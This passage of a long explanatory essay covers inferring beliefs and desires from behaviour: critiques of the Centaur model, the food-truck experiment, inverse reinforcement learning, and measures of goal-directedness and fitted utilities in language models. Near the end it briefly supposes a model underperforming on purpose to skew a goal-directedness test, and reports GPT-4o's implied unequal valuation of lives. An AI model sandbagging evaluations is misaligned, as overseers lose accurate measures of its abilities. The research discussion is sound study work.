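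Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play the part of a participant, feeding its own choices back to it. In one gambling task it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In another, some of its runs looked model-based, some model-free and some a mixture, as people's did. It also correctly predicted people's moves in a set of economic games 64% of the time, but those of an artificial player only 35% of the time. (Live Science gives 64% as Centaur's accuracy across experiments, but it comes from this one test.)

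### Does Centaur use the task?

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. For example, if a participant has alternated between two keys for 50 rounds, a model can predict her next press without knowing what the keys do. Xie and Zhu report that Centaur could still beat specialised models when the text it was given contained no information about the task.

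In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks in which it had matched people best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the participant's choices, it beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with one to always output the letter J. Always answering J would have predicted people's choices very badly, but Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

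The result with the letter J is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur is designed to forecast what a participant will do. If the text shows that a participant was told to press J but has kept pressing other keys, the sensible forecast is that she will continue. The results with missing instructions are harder to dismiss, because a psychologist who didn't know what the task was could not have used a theory of it.

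Centaur did significantly worse in all the altered versions than with the original text, though, so it probably does use some of what Liu and Ding removed. That counts against the strongest form of the criticism, which *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) calls "history sufficiency". On this view, once we know a participant's past choices $C_{1:t}$, the instructions $I$, the stimuli $S$ and the feedback $F$ tell us nothing more about the next choice:

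$$C_{t+1} \perp \{I, S, F\} \mid C_{1:t}$$

A weaker form of the criticism is that Centaur uses the layout of the text to find the choices but ignores what the text means. Removing the instructions can't test this, because it changes the layout too. The same paper therefore includes a condition that masks the content while keeping the layout. If the criticism is right, masking the content should make hardly any difference.

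This dispute affects how we read Centaur's success with new tasks. Binz and colleagues tested it on another team's experiment, which replaced the spaceship story in a familiar task with one about magic carpets. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised model did. It could have recognised the same task behind a different story, but a model that ignored the story would also do well. A better test would change something that matters to the participants, such as which option pays more.

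Other critics argue that Centaur doesn't behave like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes this to the lack of any built-in human limits, and criticises Binz and colleagues for never subjecting the model to severe tests. Musslick (2025) reports that Centaur predicts choices well but generates unhumanlike behaviour when it acts as a participant, and that a specialised model did better on a card-sorting task outside its training data. A model that forecasts well one step at a time can still simulate behaviour poorly, because the person's real choices keep correcting it only during forecasting.

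Binz and colleagues moderated their main claim before most of this criticism appeared. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), they originally presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, then toned this down for publication. The published paper describes turning the model into a unified theory as the next step. This concedes part of the criticism but doesn't settle how much of Centaur's accuracy comes from the task.

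### Forecasting experiments and imitating individuals

Ordinary language models can also predict people's responses without training on psychology experiments. In a 2024 working paper, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for studies unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, so the model's accuracy didn't come only from memorised results. Like the economists' forecasts for the key-pressing experiment, these were predictions of group averages.

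*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, tested whether a language model could imitate particular people. The researchers gave the model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a long social survey as each of them. It matched about 69% of a person's answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the people were. A version given only facts such as age, sex and race scored about 71% relative to people's own consistency.

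This measure resembles completeness, but it doesn't subtract what a naive guess would achieve, so 85% sounds better than it should. The gap between 85% and 71% is more informative because it shows that interviews about people's lives help the model predict their answers. People in these interviews talk largely about what they care about and what they think is true, so the model may well be predicting from their beliefs and desires, even though no part of it is labelled as a belief or desire.

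### What a better predictor would show

Even if a future version of Centaur predicted people far better than any theory of beliefs and desires, that would not by itself refute the account. A gym member's past attendance predicts her visits better than her plans do, but this doesn't mean that she goes without wanting anything. Whatever made her go before probably still does. Similarly, Dennett's Martian could predict from physics alone that Mrs Gardner's guests would bring wine, but they would still be bringing it because she had asked them to.

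The evidence against the belief-desire account would be stronger if a powerful predictor in the chocolate and crisps experiment made no better forecasts when given data on what people wanted and believed.

Whether the account remains the better explanation is a separate question. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether a model that matches people's behaviour therefore shares their mental processes. Both are right that matching behaviour isn't enough to explain it. Unlike a list of accurate forecasts, a belief-desire explanation also shows what would have changed the act.

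But a good predictor can help improve an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They used a language model to generate a rule for these choices, which was that people picked the product with more positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert if there was a tie. On a measure of misfit, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. In the choices that only Centaur had predicted, Binz and colleagues saw that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted blend of the two strategies, a short formula that scored 71.7 and so did as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. They developed and scored the formula on the same participants, so it still needs testing on others.

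The remaining possibility is that a successful predictor implicitly contains the belief-desire account. We could test this much as psychologists test rats. Suppose a participant has been choosing between two slot machines and nearly always picks the left one, which pays more, until the experimenter tells her that it is switched off. She will presumably move to the right one at once, as the Cambridge students mostly stopped pressing when they heard that one wrist would get no more shocks. A predictor that combines the message with her wish to win will predict this switch, while one that relies on her past choices will predict that she stays on the left.

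The experimenter could also change what the participant wants by announcing that whoever has the *fewest* points will get the prize. She should then stay with the machine that is switched off. A predictor that gets all four combinations of message and goal right, without having seen them in training, predicts as a belief-desire forecaster does. To test whether it represents the belief and the goal separately, researchers could look for the internal state that changes with the message, alter it directly, and see whether the forecast changes as if she had heard a different message.

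Finding such states in Centaur would not show where they came from. Llama was trained on text in which people constantly explain each other by beliefs and desires, so it could have learned the theory from that text whether or not the theory is true. Binz and colleagues suggest training other networks from scratch on their data. If a network trained only on coded choices and outcomes, with no ordinary language, developed states that tracked what each participant wanted and believed, those states could not have come from people's descriptions of one another.

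## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour: the food-truck experiment and inverse reinforcement learning

A network that tracked what people want and believe would have to infer this from what they do. People make such inferences constantly, sometimes after watching someone walk only a few steps. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how people do this, using short animations of a student looking for lunch.

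Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, serve a campus with only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. When the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

Viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They couldn't have inferred this from a rule such as "people want what they walk towards", because the Mexican truck never appears.

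### Working backwards from a path

The model that Baker and colleagues built starts with an imaginary agent. He sees whatever is in his line of sight and revises his beliefs accordingly. He then plans a route that should get him what he wants, and every step costs him a little. He doesn't always pick the best action, but the better an action looks to him, the more likely he is to take it:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta\,EU(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta\,EU(b)}}$$

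Here β measures how reliably he picks the better option, and is unrelated to the β of present bias. If β is 0, he acts at random. Engineers call an agent described by this model noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

With this formula, the model can calculate how likely a path $A$ is for any combination of beliefs $B$ and desires $D$. Bayes' rule then reverses the calculation:

$$P(B, D \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B, D)\,P(B, D)$$

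Suppose the student has one of three rankings of the trucks, and is sure that the far spot holds either the Mexican truck or the Lebanese one. All six combinations are equally likely at the start. His favourite lunch is worth 6 to him, his second choice 4 and his last choice 2. Walking round the building costs 1 each way, and β is 1. (These numbers are invented, and the real model considers many more possibilities.)

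If he likes Mexican food best and expects to find it, walking on is worth 6 − 1 = 5 and stopping at the Korean truck is worth 4. He therefore walks on with probability $e^5/(e^5+e^4)$, or about 0.73. Once he sees the Lebanese truck, eating there is worth 2 and going back is worth 4 − 1 = 3, so the probability that he turns back is also about 0.73. The whole path has a probability of about 0.53. The next table lists the results for all six combinations.

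| Ranking, best first | Expects to find | Walks on | Turns back | Probability given the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Mexican | 0.73 | 0.73 | 64% |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.12 | 0.73 | 10% |
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | Mexican | 0.12 | 0.73 | 10% |
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | Lebanese | 0.12 | 0.73 | 10% |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Lebanese | 0.73 | 0.05 | 4% |
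| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Mexican | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1% |

An observer should now be about 74% sure that he likes Mexican food best and 75% sure that he expected the Mexican truck. If she had only seen him walk past the Korean truck, she couldn't have told whether he was hoping for Mexican or Lebanese food.

Ramsey's method needed a long series of bets to measure both beliefs and desires. This observer needs only one walk, but she assumes much more, including how well the student plans and how likely each ranking was before the walk.

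### How closely the model matched the viewers

Sixteen people watched the animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings in 73 scenarios with the predictions of their model and of three simpler ones. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and another assumed that walking took him no effort. The third left out mental states and converted his movements towards or away from each truck directly into ratings.

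In a second experiment, 176 people knew which food the student preferred but couldn't see the food carts, and had to work out from his path where each cart was. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's judgments.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
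| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but the movement rule did about as well for beliefs. The movement rule had an advantage because the researchers fitted its weights to the viewers' own ratings, with ten weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second. It still did much worse in the other two columns. The full model used the same principles throughout, and the researchers fitted only β to people's judgments.

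The model's score of 0.91 for desires also comes mostly from predicting differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and within a type, the model's predictions for desires were hardly related to the viewers' ratings.

Like the test with the puppet Maxi, these experiments show how people attribute beliefs and desires, but not whether the attributions are true, since the student is only a triangle on a screen. Baker and colleagues suggest that real people may well plan efficiently when walking to get food, so such judgments are often right. But they add that observers may also assume rationality where people lack it, which could be why violations of expected utility theory seem so surprising. The experiment doesn't show how viewers would interpret a badly planned walk, because the analysis left out five scenarios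 that made no sense as the actions of a rational agent.

To test whether the attributions are true, researchers could ask real students about their favourite truck and what they expect to find, film them going to lunch, and have viewers guess the students' answers from the film.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Engineers have a practical reason to infer goals from behaviour. They can train a machine by rewarding it for doing well, but nobody knows how to write down a reward for a task like scrambling an egg properly. It may be easier to have the machine watch a cook and infer the cook's goal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and called it inverse reinforcement learning.

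The usual version describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, and a *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the policy that yields the most reward in the long run. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy.

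Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists independently developed much the same method to predict how people would respond to untried policies. The largest published application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery. Routes recommended using these estimates were 16% to 24% better on a global measure of route quality.

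Ng and Russell found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. The simplest assigns zero reward to everything, which makes any behaviour optimal because no alternative would earn more. Multiplying every reward by 10 also leaves the best policy unchanged.

Other alternatives are less trivial. Suppose a woman can walk to the river along the road or through a park, and always chooses the park. Perhaps the road is worth 1 to her and being in the park is worth 3. Or perhaps she dislikes being in the park (−2) but loves the view from its far gate (5). The park route totals 3 in both cases, against 1 for the road, so both explanations predict the same walk.

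This kind of ambiguity has a general form. Let $\Phi$ be any number attached to each state, and $\gamma$ the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with this one. Replacing the reward $R$ for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

adds amounts that cancel out along the way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, for a noisily rational agent in a world whose workings the observer knows, this is essentially the only ambiguity left.

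An observer can often remove this ambiguity by watching the agent under different conditions. If someone locks the park's far gate, so that no one can walk through, a woman who likes the park should still go in, but one who went for the view should take the road. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can choose the environments needs surprisingly few of them, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two suitably different environments are typically enough.

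But these results assume the observer already knows how the agent turns wants into actions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches similar conclusions for several agents with the same reward, but acknowledges that people don't follow its idealised model.

### Three explanations of a cup of tea

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

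Suppose a woman always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tea (tea 1, coffee 0) | The option she wants most | Tea |
| Coffee (tea −1, coffee 0) | The option she wants least | Tea |
| Nothing (tea 0, coffee 0) | By reflex | Tea |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So if we know nothing about how someone plans, her behaviour doesn't rule out any set of wants. This doesn't affect predictions of what she will do, because all three explanations lead to the same forecast, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to make her a drink she will like. A helper who relied on behaviour alone couldn't rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

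Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the first explanation, though most people would call it obviously simpler. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits the woman's behaviour contains enough information to produce her whole policy, and a few more lines of code can turn that policy into a reflex, with no wants at all. The perverse explanation takes only two changes of sign, one in the reward and one in the planner, so it is almost exactly as long as the sensible one.

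A realistic explanation of a person is probably longer than the reflex, because it has to separate wants from mistakes. In one experiment, reminding people of the last digits of their social security number affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the strength of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do about Allais's lotteries. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last part of their argument as a conjecture. Their result also depends on the programming language being reasonable, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program.

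The perverse explanation may seem to misuse the word "want", because according to the belief-desire law, a woman who reliably avoids coffee when she could have it doesn't want coffee. Dennett would agree. This is a good reason to reject the explanation, but it is an assumption about how wants relate to acts, and nobody could have learned it by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and think people must share them, because people often agree about what others want. Their theorem supports Davidson's claim that we can't attribute attitudes without assuming a good deal of rationality.

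But it doesn't tell us how much to assume, which is harder to settle when people are only partly rational. The gym member who stays at home may want to exercise but give too much weight to tonight's effort, or she may prefer the sofa. Both explanations are sensible, so rejecting absurd ones doesn't help us choose.

### Watching longer, asking and assuming a bias

More varied observation can rule out particular explanations. For example, a woman who could only reach for tea by reflex could not choose another drink when the tea runs out. But a critic can always revise the alternative explanation to fit the new observations. Suppose water is added to the menu. A woman who ranks the drinks tea, water, coffee and takes the best will make the same choice from any menu as a woman who ranks them coffee, water, tea and takes the worst. Both will choose tea, or water if there is no tea. Armstrong and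 Mindermann's proof already allows for more varied observation, because it assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

The experiments on habits in rats seem to avoid the problem, but only by assuming that a rat that falls ill after eating a food wants that food less. This assumption is hard to doubt.

Asking the woman what she wants gives us one more piece of behaviour to explain. If she says "tea", she may want tea, or she may be a coffee lover who always acts against her own desires. To learn what she wants from her answer, we have to assume that people usually know what they want and say so honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

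Answers to simple comparisons are ambiguous even when everyone is honest. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who choose between two options, $i$ and $j$, without always paying full attention. If $q$ is the share who choose $i$, then

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta\,(v_i - v_j) + \eta$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the values of the options, β is now the amount of attention and η is a pull towards one option by default. Suppose 73% of people say they prefer a long answer to a short one, which makes the left side about 1. Perhaps the long answer is better by 1 and people read both carefully (1 × 1 + 0). Perhaps it is better by 4, but they barely looked (0.25 × 4 + 0). Or perhaps the short answer is better by 1, and people tend to tick the longer one (1 × −1 + 2). Collecting more of the same answers would measure the 73% more precisely without showing which explanation is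 right.

Another approach is to assume that people have particular biases and estimate how strong these are. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for biases such as short-sighted planning, while also inferring the person's preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) instead uses a neural network to learn how the person plans. In simulations with five kinds of bias, this recovered more useful rewards than assuming that everyone was perfectly or noisily rational. But the researchers had programmed the simulated people, so they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones. With a real person, they could check them only against more behaviour and more assumptions.

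### How wrong assumptions distort the inferred goal

Mistakes can help an observer who knows how they depend on a person's preferences. If a woman takes tea every time, we learn that she prefers it to coffee but not by how much. If she is noisily rational with β = 1 and takes tea 73% of the time, we can infer that it is worth 1 more to her than coffee. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a similar result for people who are still learning to act well. If we know only that their losses from mistakes become negligible in the long run, we can't generally infer more than their favourite action in each situation. To learn how they rank the other actions, we have to know how their mistakes depend on what they want.

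Inferences about what people want become less accurate when the observer misidentifies the type of mistake they make. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who plans at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In simulations, this kind of error reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality did when the observer knew about it.

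An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the product in the flashy package because she couldn't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the worst case, a robot that is wrong about her options infers the opposite of what she wants.

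No model of human planning will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that one can construct tiny biases that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so more accurate models of human planning would reliably lead to better inferences.

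Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and Bhatia assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and measure error by the numerical distance between rewards. By that measure, a reward of 0.01 for tea is very close to a reward of 0.01 for coffee, though the two represent opposite preferences, and far from a reward of 100 for tea, which represents the same preference. Skalse and Abate compare reward functions by how they rank the possible policies. They work out exactly which departures from an assumed model keep the inferred reward within a given distance of the true one, and conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

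For example, suppose the gym member skips a visit that takes effort worth 6 today. An observer who assumes she gives later benefits their full weight will infer that they are worth less than 6 to her, so she is better off at home. But if she actually gives later benefits 0.7 of their weight, they could be worth anything up to about 8.6, and the visit might well be worth making. Getting this one weight wrong may lead the observer to help her cancel her membership.

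Skalse and Abate's result shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does with real people. It also matters less when a machine only has to imitate an expert, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that imitation doesn't require knowing the expert's true preferences. A machine would need to know the gym member's true preferences to act for the member in new circumstances.

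*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a passive observer can't tell a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in another where the rewards have a different scale. It suggests deliberately changing the rewards and seeing how the user responds, a method similar to the experiments that devalued a reward. This should work well when there are only a few possible biases to test, but it can't exclude every perverse planner, since a perverse coffee lover would respond to each change just as a tea lover would.

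Armstrong and Mindermann end with a case in which it might help to look inside the agent. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has those two cards. Her call fits both explanations. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below one half, and whether that estimate comes from her cards or from Bob's behaviour. But nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain, and even in a program we would need to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stood for her chance of winning.

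## Applying the account to AI agents built on language models

Alice's poker program raised the question of whether a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Programmers can make sure that it does by writing a program's beliefs and goals themselves. Nobody does this for a language model, which learns from vast amounts of text. Companies turn such models into AI agents by connecting them to software that lets them take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, and see the results. People then explain an agent's actions by attributing beliefs and desires to it, because these seem to predict what it does. So "modelling an AI agent by beliefs and desires" can mean building them in or attributing them to a trained system, and only the attribution can turn out to be false.

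### Beliefs and desires as data

Programmers have built beliefs, desires and intentions into software agents for decades. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces this kind of software to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planners, and to Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who developed a formal logic for these three states.

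A delivery robot of this kind might store the beliefs that a parcel is waiting in room 3 and that its battery is at 15%. When a sensor reports something new, one function updates the beliefs and removes contradictions. Another generates desires, here to deliver the parcel and to recharge. Because intentions, unlike desires, may not conflict, a filter picks recharging as the intention, and the robot runs a plan that a programmer usually wrote in advance. A researcher can test whether the robot went to the charger because of its belief about the battery by reading that entry, changing it and observing what the robot does.

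Some agents built on language models look similar. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town from 2023. Each has a text file of observations, plans and goals, and a language model uses this file to choose the agent's next action. One agent's file gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. But nobody programmed what the language model does with a sentence such as "You desire a party". Whether the sentence works as a desire depends on whether it changes what the agent does, so the label doesn't settle the question, although it does for the robot.

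### Agent or device

One way to decide whether to attribute goals to a system is to ask whether they explain its behaviour better than reflexes do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. A "device" follows a table of reflexes, which gives its next move from what is in front of it and the move it has just made. An "agent" wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes the best step towards it. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, then after a path $y$

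$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}(y)}{M_{\text{agent}}(y) + M_{\text{device}}(y)}$$

where $M_{\text{agent}}(y)$ is the average probability of the path over all the possible goals, and $M_{\text{device}}(y)$ is its average probability over all the possible reflexes. The odds in the next table follow from their results.

| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | 940 to 1 for agent |
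| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 12 to 1 for device |

The clumsy path is better evidence of a goal than the perfect one, because its balloon was hard to reach and a simple set of reflexes would not have reached it.

In another case the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the device description fits this path far better than the agent description. Allowing the agent to change its goal reverses this result by a wide margin. To prevent changes of goal from being used to explain away every failed prediction, Orseau and colleagues penalise each one by giving a switch at step $t$ a probability of only $1/(t+1)$. An explanation with many switches therefore scores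 badly.

The result depends on which goals and reflexes the observer considers, and here the observer considered only four goals. It also depends on how complicated the system is. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. A full description of its workings would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. For the same reason, it is tempting to attribute goals to language models.

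### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a score. They take a possible goal and ask how much better it predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice among $n$ options the score is

$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $d$ is what the system does and $\pi_\beta(d)$ is the probability that a noisily rational agent with that goal would do it. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the system's actual behaviour, and β is set to whatever value predicts best.

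The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Guessing at random scores $\ln \tfrac{1}{2}$, or −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best forecast from "it wants cheese" scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

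Behaviour gets a lower score when its goal is easier to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, the score for the best possible behaviour fell because more ways of moving would have reached the target anyway.

For language models, the score depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly that output, just as Dennett's lectern can be given a desire to do whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how far a language model aims at its own text would tell us little. Researchers have to choose outcomes in the world, such as whether a program runs, and the score will be misleadingly low if they overlook the outcome that matters.

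A high score also applies only to the situations observed. If the cheese has always been under a lamp, "it wants cheese" and "it wants to be under the lamp" get the same score, and telling them apart requires moving the lamp.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, examines whether one can read a system's internal states as beliefs that change as a rational agent's would, and its actions as the right ones given those beliefs and some goal. It doesn't compare forecasts. This approach would suit a small machine whose workings are fully known, but researchers are far from knowing a language model's workings that well.

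### Trying hard and being able

An agent can fail because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's result $R$ with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full ability}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

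In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To estimate how well the model could do, Everitt and colleagues first gave it the separate task of estimating one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, careful measuring would give 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

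In tests of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task, and most scored below 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

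Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method also assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks. If it underperformed there too, the method would underestimate its abilities and its score would be too high.

A model with a low score may still have had a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, not what else it may be pursuing.

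### Mistakes that fit a false belief

An agent with a false belief can also make a wrong move that is reasonable given that belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved through mazes it could see in full.

The researchers trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurred, and at best about three quarters of the squares were right. The researchers worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. About 58% of the model's wrong moves were right on the reconstructed maps, so those errors may have come from a false picture of the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

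Two of their other results are reasons for caution. First, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82% across maze sizes), which suggests that the reconstruction misses some of what the model uses. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also made more moves count as correct. Second, when they altered the model's internal activity, its choice of move changed only if they altered every layer at once. They could read something like a belief from that activity, but they haven't shown that this state guides the model's moves.

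### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

The mazes came with a goal. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have preferences of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, showed them to a model two at a time and made it say which it preferred. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce its answers. In their formula, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the model prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

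$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu_x$ is 1, $\mu_y$ is 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The more capable a model was, the better a single scale of utilities fitted its answers. Among the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. These models also tended to value a gamble at about the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Some of the implied values were disturbing. Curves fitted to the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

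The order of the options can affect such answers. Mazeika's team presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaged the results. If a model always picked the first outcome, each would be chosen 50% of the time, and the fit would give them equal utilities. The model would appear to have compared the outcomes and judged them equally good, although it had ignored their content.

The way a question is put also affects the answer. A model given only two options has to name one, even if it would have said that all lives count equally if the question had allowed it. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers to surveys about cultural values changed markedly with the format of the questions.

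Mazeika's team did reword and translate the questions and relabel the options, and the utilities stayed much the same. Both findings can be right, because a ranking of 500 very different outcomes will look stable as long as the model always puts curing a disease above starting a war, even if its answers to close comparisons vary. The exchange rate between lives depends on close comparisons, so it is much less secure than the finding that large models rank outcomes fairly consistently. Anyone could check the exchange rate by adding the answer "neither is better" and counting how often the model chooses it.

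Even a perfect fit would show only that some scale of utilities reproduces the model's answers. The model gets none of the outcomes it chooses, and it has learned from the writing of people who mostly prefer cures to wars. So we also need to know whether the fitted utilities predict what a model does when it isn't asked about its preferences. Mazeika's team found that more capable models also more often chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility when answering open-ended questions. This is some evidence that the utilities do predict such behaviour, though the models were still only answering questions.

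### What models say they value and what they choose

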